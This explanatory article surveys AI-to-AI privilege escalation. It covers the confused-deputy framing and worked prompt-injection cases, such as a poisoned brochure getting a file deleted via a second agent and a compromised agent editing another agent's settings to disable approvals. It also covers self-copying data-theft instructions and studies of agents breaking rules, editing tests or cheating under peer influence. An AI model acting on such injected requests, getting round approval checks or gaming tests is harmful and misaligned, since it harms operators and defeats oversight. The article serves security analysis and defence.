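# AI-to-AI privilege escalation: why agents that resist prompt injection can still obey malicious requests from other agents

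## What it means for one agent to gain another agent's privileges

AI-to-AI privilege escalation is a security failure in systems where several AI agents work together. Someone who lacks permission for an action, such as deleting a file, uses one agent to pass the order to another that has permission, and the second agent carries it out. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) used the term "AI agent privilege escalation" after language models that had refused a malicious command from a user or a document ran it for another agent. The name is recent, but the ideas behind it are older, and most of them come from ordinary computer security.

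### Agents, tools and message roles

A language model on its own produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a terminal or a database, that it can decide to use. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent tracks its situation from one turn to the next and carries out multi-step plans. Chu's definition also counts messages to other agents, along with tool use, as a way for an agent to change its surroundings.

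A developer describes each tool to the model in text, giving its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name and arguments. The application around the model reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. What an agent can do therefore depends largely on things outside the model: the tools the developer connected, the passwords or keys those tools use, and the user account under which the application runs. An agent with a terminal, for example, can delete any file that account can delete.

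All of this reaches the model as one long sequence of text, so each message usually has a role that helps a chat model tell the parts apart. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on a format called harmony, which has five roles. System messages hold basic settings such as the current date. Developer messages hold the instructions of whoever built the application, which most people call the system prompt. User messages typically hold the input to the model, assistant messages hold the model's output, and tool messages hold the results of tool calls. When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks the roles in that order, with system messages highest and tool messages lowest. Anthropic's interface for its Claude models was simpler in 2025. Anthropic trained the models on alternating user and assistant turns and gave developers a separate field for the system prompt.

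Neither format has a role for another agent. A developer who connects two agents therefore has to put the first agent's output in some other role, and the obvious choices are user and tool, which have quite different ranks in harmony. The user role fits more easily, because OpenAI (2024) described it as a place for input from end users and a catch-all for data that developers want to give the model. An agent's request in a user message has the same rank as an instruction from a person.

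Newer interfaces have begun to mark messages between agents. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide to a trial feature of the GPT-5.6 models, describes a separate item type for these messages, with fields for the author and recipient. The fields identify which agent wrote a message, but the guide does not state how much authority the recipient should grant the author.

### Prompt injection, and a small example

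Roles label the parts of the text, but a model can follow an instruction that appears in any part. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In direct injection, the attacker types a malicious instruction into the agent's input. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the instruction in material the agent will read later, such as a web page or a report, and the agent's user may know nothing about it.

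Agents often receive documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which supplies facts that the model lacks or has out of date. The operator keeps a searchable collection of texts. When a question comes in, a search tool picks out the most relevant passages, and the application adds them to the model's input along with the question. Anyone who can add a document to the collection can therefore get text into that input without interacting with the model directly. A document that contains a hidden malicious instruction is called a poisoned document.

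A small office might have two agents. The first answers staff questions about a folder of documents. It can search and read the folder, but it has no terminal. The second manages the file server and has a terminal. When a job needs the terminal, the first agent can send the second a request, called a peer request. The agent that sends it is the calling agent, and the agent that receives it is the invoked agent.

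An employee asks the calling agent about a supplier's delivery terms. The agent's search returns several passages, including one from the supplier's brochure in which someone has hidden an instruction to delete an old meeting agenda from the server. The calling agent cannot delete anything, but it has a description of the invoked agent's abilities, so it asks that agent to remove the agenda. The invoked agent deletes the file and reports that the job is done, and the employee gets a correct answer about delivery terms. The harm is trivial, but the supplier has deleted a file on a server where it has no account.

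The office had some reason to think that two agents were safer than one. Anthropic lists limits on tools among the benefits of subagents, the helper agents to which its coding agent Claude Code can delegate work. The office gave its dangerous tool only to an agent that reads no outside text. The peer request gets around this separation by letting outside text influence that agent through the agent that reads it. The invoked agent may also have little chance to notice that the request came from a brochure. Subagents in Anthropic's development kit each start in a fresh conversation, and an agent that starts this way would see the request to delete an agenda but not the brochure.

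### Privilege escalation and the confused deputy

The glossary entry *privilege* from NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines a privilege as a right to access an otherwise restricted object or resource. It describes privileges as *authorized* behaviour, meaning behaviour that some authority permits in policy or rules. An agent may be able to do more than it is authorized to do. The invoked agent can use its terminal to delete every file its account can reach, but the office presumably meant to authorize much less, and quite likely nobody wrote down the limits.

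Privilege escalation normally means that an intruder gains access rights they did not have before. *What is privilege escalation?*, an IBM explainer by Lindemulder and Kosinski, gives the standard case of an attacker who moves from a basic user account to an administrator's account. Security practitioners call this vertical escalation. Penetrify's *What is Privilege Escalation?*, a vendor's glossary entry, distinguishes it from horizontal escalation, in which the attacker reaches the resources of another user at the same level.

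The office example doesn't fit either picture very well. The supplier and the calling agent got a component to perform one action it was allowed to perform, but neither of them acquired a permission. After the deletion, the calling agent has the same tools as before, and the supplier still has no account.

In this pattern, which programmers have called the confused deputy since the 1980s, someone who lacks a privilege induces a program that legitimately has it to use it on their behalf. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* gave the pattern its name and described an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The deputy was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Users could choose the file where the compiler stored debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in its home directory, so the staff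 had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy finds no faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when the compiler received its licence. He concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

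The obvious fixes failed. Banning the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and banning the whole directory would block people with good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy came to favour the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. Under that scheme, the user gives the compiler a token for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file has no such token to give.

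The invoked agent in the office is in the same position as the compiler. The operator gives it terminal access, and it uses that access to carry out the calling agent's requests. Promptfoo's *Agent Confused Deputy Escalation*, an entry in the vendor's list of vulnerabilities, applies Hardy's term to cases where a low-privilege agent steers a high-privilege one into running sensitive tools. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) includes a very similar attack in its catalogue of threats. A generative model proposed the threats and an expert reviewed them, so the catalogue is better evidence that people worry about the attack than that anyone has carried it out.

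The comparison breaks down in one respect: a language model can recognize a harmful command and refuse it, which Hardy's compiler could not do. Developers put a good deal of effort into training models to do this. Only experiments can settle whether this defence still works when the request comes from another agent.

### A definition

AI-to-AI privilege escalation occurs when four conditions hold together:

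1. The party from whom an order originates has no permission for the action.
2. The calling agent has no permission for it either, and the invoked agent does.
3. The order reaches the invoked agent as a request from the calling agent.
4. The invoked agent performs the action because of that request, and nobody entitled to order the action has ordered it.

In the office example, the originating party is whoever hid the line in the brochure. It could also be an insider, such as an employee who may read files but not delete them, and who gets a file deleted by asking the document agent. That case involves no injection. The originating party could even be the calling agent itself, if it misreads a harmless sentence and requests a deletion that nobody proposed. The definition rightly ignores motive and the size of the damage, since a party without permission to delete a file still lacks it when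 the file is worthless.

The second condition separates this failure from ordinary indirect injection. If the office had given the document agent a terminal, the brochure could have caused the deletion without a second agent. That would be a serious weakness, but in a single agent.

The office example arguably counts as privilege escalation, even though every part of the system did what its builders made it to do: the search tool searched, the calling agent delegated, and the invoked agent carried out a request. Open Measure's *Privilege Escalation (Dictionary Entry)* distinguishes escalation from privilege abuse because escalation requires someone to subvert the system so that it no longer functions as expected. No one who sets up a document search expects a supplier's brochure to cause files to be deleted, so the example seems to meet that test. That each part worked as built is still some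 reason to object to the word "escalation". The same reasoning applies to Hardy's compiler, which also worked as built but not as people expected.

Lupinacci and colleagues use the phrase with a different emphasis, to mean that requests from other AI systems get past a model's safety filters. Their usage concerns the model's greater readiness to comply, whereas the four conditions concern access. The two often occur together, but not always. An invoked agent that is as suspicious of other agents as it is of people may still delete the agenda, because a request to remove an old file looks harmless from anyone. That would be privilege escalation even though the agent places no special trust in other agents.

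### Neighbouring problems

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, gave a nearly identical name to a different attack. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a September 2025 post on his blog Embrace The Red, notes that many programmers run two coding agents on the same project, such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. An attacker takes control of the first agent through an indirect injection. That agent then edits the second agent's settings files, where it can add a malicious source of tools or approve commands in advance. The next time the programmer starts the second agent, it loads the altered settings and runs the attacker's code. The second agent can then change the first agent's settings in the same way, and Rehberger describes the agents as able to "free" each other.

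Rehberger showed that a prompt injection could make Copilot edit its own settings and turn off the requirement for user approval. Well-designed agents can no longer change their own settings, but *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) explains that the vulnerability returns when a different agent works in the same place. Rehberger reported his demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough for an immediate fix. Six months later, *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that the technique still worked, even though agents had become better at protecting themselves.

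In Rehberger's attack, the second agent gains *new* permissions without receiving any request from the first, and it keeps them until someone notices. The invoked agent in the office, by contrast, uses permissions it already had, once, because another agent asked. A model that refused every peer request would be just as exposed to Rehberger's attack, so the remedies involve preventing agents from changing one another's settings. The distinction is less clear when an agent changes the instruction files that coding agents read when they start, which Rehberger also describes. An order that one agent leaves in such a file for another works much like an unsigned peer request.

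Self-copying prompts differ from privilege escalation. They cause an agent to repeat them in its own messages, and they may spread from agent to agent this way without any agent gaining a permission. Escalation doesn't require copying either, since the brochure example needed only one request.

In collusion, agents work together towards an end that their operators would reject, with no attacker behind it. Chu counts it among the threats that researchers have severely neglected. Embrace The Red describes agents coordinating for malicious purposes as a plausible long-term development, though this is only one researcher's expectation. Collusion and escalation can overlap, since a colluding agent may well let its partner use one of its tools. But the invoked agent in collusion shares its partner's aim, so it isn't a confused deputy like the one in the office example, which has no aim of its own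 concerning the agenda.

### Where the definition comes under strain

Suppose the employee owns the meeting agenda and tells the document agent to delete it. The document agent has no terminal, so it asks the terminal agent to delete the file, perhaps in the same words that the brochure led it to use. This is ordinary delegation, and the definition's first condition excludes it because the order came from someone entitled to give it, even though, as in the brochure case, an agent without permission asked for the deletion and an agent with permission performed it.

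An agent cannot tell from a request's wording alone whether to obey it, because that depends on the request's provenance, the record of where it originally came from. Hardy ran into the same difficulty at Tymshare, where a request to write into the compiler's directory might come from someone entitled to make it. An invoked agent that refused all requests from other agents would be safe but useless, because its job is to take such requests.

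Provenance does not always give a clear answer either, because people tend to give orders in general terms. If the employee asks for the folder to be tidied and the document agent decides that this includes deleting the agenda, the order came from a person with the right to delete the file, but that person never asked for the deletion. Whether the fourth condition holds depends on what the order to tidy up covers. The definition does not specify this, so in practice the operator would have to decide.

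Agents that work together often have the same privileges. In the trial feature for GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives every agent in a group the tools that the developer configured for the request, and tells each agent that the others have the same tools. In Anthropic's development kit, if the developer lists no tools for a subagent, it receives every tool that Anthropic makes available to subagents. If the document agent also has a terminal but still passes the brochure's instruction to its colleague, the second condition fails, because the colleague does the work without adding any permission that the document agent lacked. The supplier has still gained privileges it should not have, but it gained them through the document agent, which could have deleted the agenda itself.

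Agents with the same tools can still have different privileges, so escalation between them is possible. Two agents may have identical terminals while one works for the sales team and the other for the payroll office, each with its own team's files. If the sales agent asks the payroll agent for a salary list, that is horizontal escalation in the ordinary sense. Two agents may also share a terminal while the system prompt of one forbids deletions. By NIST's definition, that agent lacks the privilege to delete files, even though no technical control prevents it from doing so.

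Small differences in set-up also matter. A newer OpenAI interface for agents lets subagents inherit tools that the developer has connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside services, together with the credentials for those tools. Subagents do not get function tools, which the developer's own application runs. A subagent that has read a poisoned document may therefore have privileges to gain from the main agent, and it would make its request in the report it sends back.

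One version of the equal case falls outside the definition but is still a concern. The document agent might refuse to run a command on its own terminal but pass it to the other agent, which might run it. Neither agent gains access, since both already had the same terminal. The attacker gains compliance with a command that the first agent refused, which is what Lupinacci and colleagues had in mind when they called the effect an escalation.

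## Experiments that vary who is asking

Lupinacci and colleagues found that models ran commands for another agent after refusing them from a user or a document. To learn whether the sender itself makes the difference, an experimenter has to keep the request the same and change only who appears to be making it. Several groups tried something close to this in 2026. Some recorded whether a model complied with a harmful request or broke a rule, and others only whether it changed its answer to a factual or moral question. The second kind of result is weaker evidence here, because a model that accepts another model's correction may still refuse to delete files for it.

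### Rewording, planning and approval

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, examined how a harmful request passes from one agent to another. They wrote 30 harmful scenarios, ranging from leaked credentials to fraudulent payments, and sent them through pairs of models. The planner, representing the calling agent, turns a request into steps. The executor, representing the invoked agent, receives the steps and responds. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the planner for three of the four executors, and GPT-4o-mini was the planner when Claude was the executor. The executors had no tools and only wrote text. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the text performed the harmful task or gave detailed instructions for it, so the study measures willingness to do harm rather than actual harm.

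Each scenario had an explicit version, which stated the harmful aim, and a version that Liu and colleagues reworded to look like routine work. For instance, an order to delete the table of users from a live database became a clean-up of an outdated table. Some executors received one of these versions directly. Others received the planner's steps for the reworded version as an ordinary user message. In the two full pipeline conditions, the steps came with a system prompt that said the planner had validated and approved the task and ordered the executor to carry out each step. With three trials per scenario, each percentage below is based on 90 answers.

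| What the executor received | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request, directly | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| Reworded request, directly | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Planner's steps for the reworded request, as a user message | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| Planner's steps for the explicit request, presented as approved | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |
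| Planner's steps for the reworded request, presented as approved | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |

Gemini's compliance rose from 8.9% to 38.9% because each change increased it. Rewording the request added 14 points, the planner 4 and the approval prompt 11, which account for the 30-point rise after rounding. This split depends on the order of the changes. When the request stayed explicit, the planner and the approval prompt together raised compliance to 37.8%, and rewording then added only about one point. Perhaps the planner's steps read like routine work whether or not the attacker had reworded the request. If so, a calling agent can disguise a harmful order without anyone intending it to.

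GPT-4o-mini's compliance rate started and ended at 43.3% because two large effects cancelled out. Rewording the requests raised it by 21 points, the planner lowered it by 23, and the approval prompt made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to the planner's refusals. In a further analysis, GPT-4o-mini complied in 6.3% of cases when the planner had refused and in 78.6% when the planner had produced steps. The 78.6% rate is higher than the 64.4% for reworded requests sent directly, so the planner seemed to protect the executor only by refusing.

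That explanation probably covers less than half of the fall. The Claude planner refused 46.7% of the explicit requests used in the further analysis, but only 8.9% of the reworded requests, where the 23-point fall occurred. Refusals can therefore account for at most 9 points of that fall. The rest must come from something else, such as caveats in the planner's steps or partial refusals that the classifier missed.

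Claude's compliance instead fell under the approval prompt, from 25.6% to 8.9%. The experiment cannot establish why, because the prompt changed several things at once. It gave Claude the role of executor, included a claim that someone had already checked the task, and required Claude to follow every step. One plausible explanation is that the claim of prior approval made a dubious task look more suspicious. The planner's text may also have mattered. When Claude Haiku was both planner and executor, the approval prompt lowered compliance by only about 6 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

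Other tests suggest that compliance depends heavily on the exact wording of the executor's instructions. In a separate run, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek each complied with 60% of the reworded requests under the approval prompt. When the prompt told them to evaluate the task independently, compliance fell to 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 23.3% for DeepSeek. Under a neutral prompt about processing instructions, with no claim of approval, GPT-4o-mini complied with 70% and DeepSeek with 46.7%. A fixed disposition to trust planners is unlikely to explain such large changes from one sentence of the prompt.

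With only 30 scenarios, none of the twelve separate estimates for rewording, planner and approval remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Liu and colleagues therefore added 84 scenarios adapted from public benchmarks to estimate the effect of rewording more precisely. Rewording raised compliance by 16 points for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini and by 24 for DeepSeek, and had no visible effect on Claude. The approval effect was smaller on the added scenarios. It was clearest when one model filled both roles, raising compliance by 18 to 23 points for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and DeepSeek, and these estimates remained significant after correction.

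The judge is a weak point. As judge, GPT-4o-mini counted 13 to 28 points more compliance, depending on the executor, than the most lenient reading of the same outputs by Claude and Gemini judges. On a smaller sample judged by Claude, the rewording effect disappeared for GPT-4o-mini as executor. No human checked each scenario to confirm that the reworded request still had the same harmful aim. Deleting an outdated table is ordinary maintenance, and a model with no other information has little reason to refuse it. Some of the rewording effect may therefore come from models complying with requests that no longer looked harmful.

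This is still directly relevant to malicious peer requests, since an attacker can choose the wording. But no conditions compared the same steps requested by a user and by a planner that didn't claim approval. The approval effect is the closest estimate of trust in the planner, and it mixes the planner's identity with an explicit assurance that the work is safe.

### The same answer under different labels

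A cleaner way to test whether the sender's identity matters is to change only a label. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this as one control in a larger study, *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. One agent drafts an answer, and a second agent, which has its own evidence, gives the final one. Most of the tasks were factual questions, and one set involved writing database queries. The second agent could answer 2,667 items correctly on its own, but after reading the first agent's message it got 297 of them (11.1%) wrong. In the worst combination of model and task, it got 32% wrong. Gong and colleagues checked 82 of the answers that had gone from right to wrong and found that 77 repeated the first agent's specific mistake.

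If models defer to a message because a teammate sent it, they should defer less when it isn't attributed to a teammate. Gong and colleagues presented the same message as a teammate's work, as "unverified tool output", or with no source at all, and the second agent abandoned correct answers about equally often in each case. For GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, an equivalence test, which can show that a difference is small rather than merely undetected, put the differences within 5 points. There was too little data to settle this for a third model, Kimi, or for one of the two question sets. Reversing the message's conclusion changed accuracy in every combination tested, so the second agent was responding mainly to what the message claimed rather than to how its source was labeled.

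This is strong evidence about factual agreement, but it has limited bearing on harmful requests. Lupinacci and colleagues proposed that safety training teaches models to refuse requests from people but not from other AI systems. Such a gap could appear only on requests that a model would normally refuse. A wrong answer about a film director gives the model nothing to refuse, so even a large gap would not show up.

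Labels do make a difference in other settings. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them that a group of friends, human experts or other language models had all given a certain answer. When the prompt attributed a wrong answer to nine experts, the models followed it on 36.5% of reading questions, compared with 16.0% when it attributed the answer to nine language models. On moral questions the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%. Friends had about the same influence as language models.

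In a second experiment by Bajaj and Tiganj, models modestly preferred an AI's opinion to a layperson's. The prompt reported that one person and one language model disagreed. If the person was an expert, models that changed their answer moved to the expert's side in 81% to 95% of cases. If the person was a friend, 60% to 72% of changes went towards the language model. Models seldom changed their answers, however, and all of the advice reached them inside a user's question, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would obey an AI's orders.

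Comparing another AI with the model's own user is more relevant here than comparing friends or experts. Wang and Koch (2026) made this comparison in *Beyond Sycophancy*, using 78 moral dilemmas. They first recorded each model's position on a seven-point scale. Then they presented a different position as the earlier answer of the model itself, the user or another AI, and counted how often the model came to prefer it to its original choice. GPT-4o preferred the new position 91% of the time when it was presented as its own, 44% when it was presented as the user's and 17% when it was presented as another AI's. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the same order with smaller gaps, at 80%, 61% and 49%. The small model Qwen-2.5 preferred the new position 100% of the time when it was presented as either its own or the user's, and 61% when it was presented as another AI's.

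Newer models were less easily swayed, whichever source an answer was attributed to. The gap between answers attributed to the model itself and those attributed to another AI shrank to between 5 and 27 points, though it never reversed. These results concern moral judgements rather than actions, and "another AI" in a prompt is vaguer than a planner handing over a task. Still, the older models ranked another AI below the user, and a general trust in AI peers would predict the opposite.

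*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) provides the most informative result about sources, although it did not involve an AI sender. The experiment attributed the same wrong trivia answer either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. The source overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. The user had less influence in most models, but OLMo-2 followed both about equally and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both.

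Kumar and Chopra then examined the internal states of some of the models, which are long lists of numbers computed as a model processes text. They estimated how each kind of endorsement shifted these numbers, then subtracted the shift to see how the model behaved without it. In Qwen3.5, subtracting the shift associated with a source lowered agreement with sources by about 70 points and agreement with users by 17. Subtracting the user's shift lowered agreement with users by 42 points and with sources by 11. Two other models showed a similar separation.

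This lends some support to the general idea behind the training-gap explanation. Deference to users and deference to other sources depend on partly different mechanisms, so training a model to stand up to its users may leave its deference to other sources largely intact. The trivia experiments don't show whether the same is true of refusing harmful requests, or whether a model treats another agent more like a user or more like a source.

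### Rank, orders and claimed permission

A peer request can also carry a claim to authority. The calling agent may present itself as a supervisor or report that a manager has agreed to the action. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested the effect of rank. Language models played pairs such as a principal and a teacher, and one asked the other for something that models should decline. Some of these requests were as mild as a dirty joke. All six models complied more often when the requester had the higher status, but only by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. GPT-5, for example, went from 5.2% to 7.4%.

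This study does measure harmful compliance, in the form of unsafe text. Both speakers were language models, but each was playing a person, so the experiment varies the requester's rank and does not test what happens when the requester is openly an AI. The effects are also much smaller than the effect of rewording that Liu and colleagues found in the models that responded to it, although the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

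Rank mattered far more when models had to decide whether to break a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up twelve models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. An environmental regulation favoured certified suppliers, but the cheapest of these charged $5,200 for an order that an uncertified supplier would fill for $2,800. Okamoto and colleagues tested each model at four levels of enforcement, from no mention of a fine to a large one. When a manager gave general permission to use any supplier, compliance dropped to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and enforcement level. A board policy to cut costs was at least as damaging, and nearly eliminated compliance in five models regardless of the fine.

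Employees who simply claimed authority had less success. With a small fine for violations, GPT-OSS still complied with the regulation in 67% of trials when an employee bluntly said the decision was theirs. It complied in only 9% when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, and no other model did better under that pressure. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that models recognize an open assertion of power as a challenge to the rule, whereas a deadline looks like a normal part of work. As with rewording, an attacker making a peer request may gain more from a believable business reason than from an impressive sender.

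These results may not apply to malicious requests. Buying toner from an uncertified supplier is a minor violation, and a company manager has at least some standing to give purchasing orders. The prompts also presented the regulation as a neutral fact rather than a command, which made it easier for a model to treat it as optional.

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are more recent models. Each agent had to repair software, but one of the tests it had to pass was faulty and it was not allowed to edit the tests, so it could succeed only by breaking that rule. Some agents read that another agent had edited the test without penalty. Others read a forged note claiming that a human principal, meaning someone whose instructions the agent is meant to follow, had authorized the edit.

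Across the different prompts and tools, the agents made no forbidden edits in 53 valid runs with the colleague's example and three in 52 with the forged note. GPT-5.6 Sol made two of the three, both when it had unrestricted tools. Gemini made the other and undid it on the next turn. Claude never edited the test, and said it rejected the note because the note's origin gave the note no authority to override the original restriction. This fits the interpretation that suspicion explains Claude's behaviour under the approval prompt, though the models and tasks are different.

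Three edits against none is too small a difference to support a strong conclusion. Zhang's stricter prompt also told agents never to treat a peer's behaviour as permission, which would have reduced the effect of the example. The other prompt lacked this instruction, and its 16 runs with an unpunished peer produced no edits either. A bigger limitation is that the peer only set an example and did not ask the agent to do anything, so the runs measure imitation rather than obedience.

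Even a peer's example can affect how agents justify cheating. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which some agents saw a message from a peer that had cheated and others had a silent peer. Among the agents that went on to cheat, 13.7% of those who saw the message called their behaviour normal or common practice, compared with 3.4% of those with a silent peer. One told its user that it was following the team's established practice. These percentages cover only agents that cheated, so they don't measure how much the message increased cheating.

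*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing requests and real operations. Its agents used simulated apps and sometimes came across a request from someone other than the user. They acted on these requests at similar rates regardless of the named sender. This result measures unwanted actions, and it is consistent with Gong and colleagues' finding that the name on a message can be unimportant.

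### One request through different channels

A label is text that identifies a message's source, and a channel is the part of the input that contains the message. Developers often have to put a request from another agent in either a user message or a tool result, so any difference in how the model treats these two channels could look like a difference in how much it trusts people and agents.

In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) found that the position of a malicious instruction makes a large difference to whether models obey it. They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 98 malicious instructions. Each instruction's text stayed exactly the same while its position changed. In the main comparison, it appeared either in the user's message or in material belonging to a tool, usually the tool's description. The model had the same tools both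 times, and an attack succeeded if the model made the tool call the attacker wanted. The test therefore measured harmful actions, although the tools were simulated.

Most models were more likely to follow the instruction when it came in the user's message than when it came with a tool. Llama 3.3 70B followed it 79.3% of the time from the user and 40.1% of the time from a tool. The gap was smaller for models whose developers advertise them for agent work. On average, their attack success rate was 12 points lower when the instruction came with a tool, compared with 36 points lower for general-purpose models. GPT-OSS 120B, one of the agent-oriented models, had a success rate 10.5 points higher when the instruction came with a tool.

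Position within the tool material mattered even more. Agent-oriented models followed 53.3% of instructions placed in a tool's description and only 6.7% of those in a tool's output. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data. A developer who passes on a peer agent's request as a user message would therefore give it much more influence than one who returns it as a tool result. The invoked agent might obey the request in the first case and ignore it in the second, even if it places no special trust in other agents.

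Access to tools can also confuse the comparison. Qwen3 Next complied with 16.0% of the malicious instructions in a user message when it had no tools, and 83.7% when it had them. Part of that increase comes from a change in scoring, because without tools a judge had to decide from the text what counted as compliance. An experiment comparing a user with a peer therefore has to give the model the same tools in both cases and score them the same way.

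Syed and Yasaei did not include another agent among their senders. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) used messages between agents and separated the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message. Some agents received the real message from the previous agent, some received a neutral message in the same format, and some received none. In groups of four on tasks where communication was optional, policy violations occurred in 21.4% of trial blocks with the real message, 5.0% with the neutral one and 1.0% with none. In pairs, the figures were 31.7%, 4.7% and 0.9%.

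Most of the increase in these executed violations thus came from what the other agent wrote, though the neutral message also produced a few more violations than no message. The experiment did not present the same messages as coming from a user, so it does not show whether a user's message would have had the same effect.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) does find that an agent's identity can matter to another agent. It studied orchestrators, which assign work to subagents and decide what to do with the results. Changing the identity displayed for a subagent influenced whose response the orchestrator trusted. Orchestrators acted on a risky response in 72.0% of cases on average even when a subagent contradicted it. Hiding the identity labels was the most consistent of the runtime defences tested. But the labels distinguished one AI from another, so the study cannot show whether an orchestrator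 would have trusted a person less. The messages were also results returned by subagents rather than orders.

### Whether AI peers get special trust

The experiments give little sign that models have a general trust in other AI systems, which would make a message more persuasive when its label changes from a person to an AI. Wang and Koch found that older models gave another AI's view less weight than the user's, and the models that Bajaj and Tiganj tested gave much more weight to human experts than to other language models. When Gong and colleagues removed the teammate label, little changed. The preference for a language model over a friend is an exception, but it concerned a small number of changed answers to yes-or-no questions.

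These results are fairly good evidence against the claim that models broadly defer to AI. They are much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that models refuse *harmful requests* less often when another agent makes them. The studies with the cleanest sender labels did not use harmful requests, and those that did either changed something else along with the sender or left out AI senders. On present evidence, a message's wording and position in the input are better-supported explanations for obedience to peer requests than the sender being an AI. Claiming that a request has been approved also makes some models more likely to comply, but seems to make Claude less likely to.

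An experimenter could test the narrower claim by presenting one harmful request, word for word, as coming from either a person or another agent. Each version would appear once in a user message and once in a tool result, with the same tools and scoring throughout. If the agent label raised compliance in both positions, safety training would probably have the gap that Lupinacci and colleagues suspect. If only the position mattered, developers could reduce the problem by changing where they put requests from other agents, without retraining the model. The test would need current models, since several of the studies above relied on models from 2024 and 2025, and Wang and Koch found that newer ones responded less to who was supposedly speaking.

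## How hostile text becomes a colleague's request

In several of the experiments on who is asking, the researchers wrote or labelled the other agent's message themselves. An outside attacker can seldom do that. The attacker can publish a web page, file a support ticket or send a brochure, but then needs an agent inside the system to turn that text into a request to another agent. The request that the second agent receives may contain no trace of the attacker.

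### Where the outsider disappears

In the office with two agents, the supplier's hidden instruction goes through six steps:

1. The search tool picks out a passage from the brochure. The application knows which file the passage came from and may know who supplied the file.
2. The application adds the passage to the calling agent's input, next to the employee's question. It can attach the file's name or mark the passage as outside material.
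3. The calling agent plans what to do next. Everything in its input can influence the plan, and the model keeps no reliable record of which passage led to which sentence.
4. The calling agent writes a request to remove an old agenda. The wording is its own, and it has no particular reason to mention the supplier.
5. The application delivers the request, often into a fresh conversation. The invoked agent may see who sent it, but not what the sender had been reading.
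6. The invoked agent deletes the file. The server receives a valid command from an account that has permission to delete files.

At the first two steps, a check can still recognize that the passage came from an outsider, because the passage is still attached to its source. From the fourth step on, a check that reads only the request cannot tell, because a legitimate request can have the same wording.

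At the fourth step, the application can still identify that the calling agent had read outside material before making the request, because the application put the supplier's text into the agent's input. This doesn't show whether the material caused the request. If the office blocked every deletion by an agent that had read a brochure, it would also block deletions that employees wanted. The warning that the agent had read outside material is rough, and it is lost unless the application sends it along with the request or gives it to whatever authorization check controls access to the terminal.

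The invoked agent could ask the calling agent why it wants the file deleted, but this is a weak safeguard. The calling agent would answer with the same brochure still in its input, and it might well describe the deletion as part of the employee's job.

If the calling agent paraphrases the hostile instruction instead of copying it word for word, it also leaves much less evidence for a filter further along, which can no longer rely on searching for the attacker's phrases.

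### Instructions that copy themselves

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) simulated an early attack on teams of agents. The first agent in a chain read an email, a PDF or a web page, and the others turned its findings into an answer. An instruction in the document told each agent to abandon its normal task, do something that suited its own tools, and repeat the whole instruction to the next agent.

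In the data theft version, the instruction also had a space for stolen information. The reading agent passed the instruction to an agent with access to a database, which filled the space with records. A coding agent then wrote a program to send them to the attacker. This is privilege escalation under the four conditions, since neither the document's author nor the agent that read it had access to the database.

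Lee and Tiwari compared this self-copying attack with a simpler one, closer to the office example, in which the document got the first agent to give the second an order but didn't tell the second to pass it on. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the simpler attack struggled to compromise more than two agents. The self-copying attack could compromise more, although its success rate was about 20% lower than when all the agents shared a full message history.

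When more than three agents shared a history, the simpler attack was somewhat better at stealing data than the self-copying one, probably because copying gave every agent an extra task it could get wrong.

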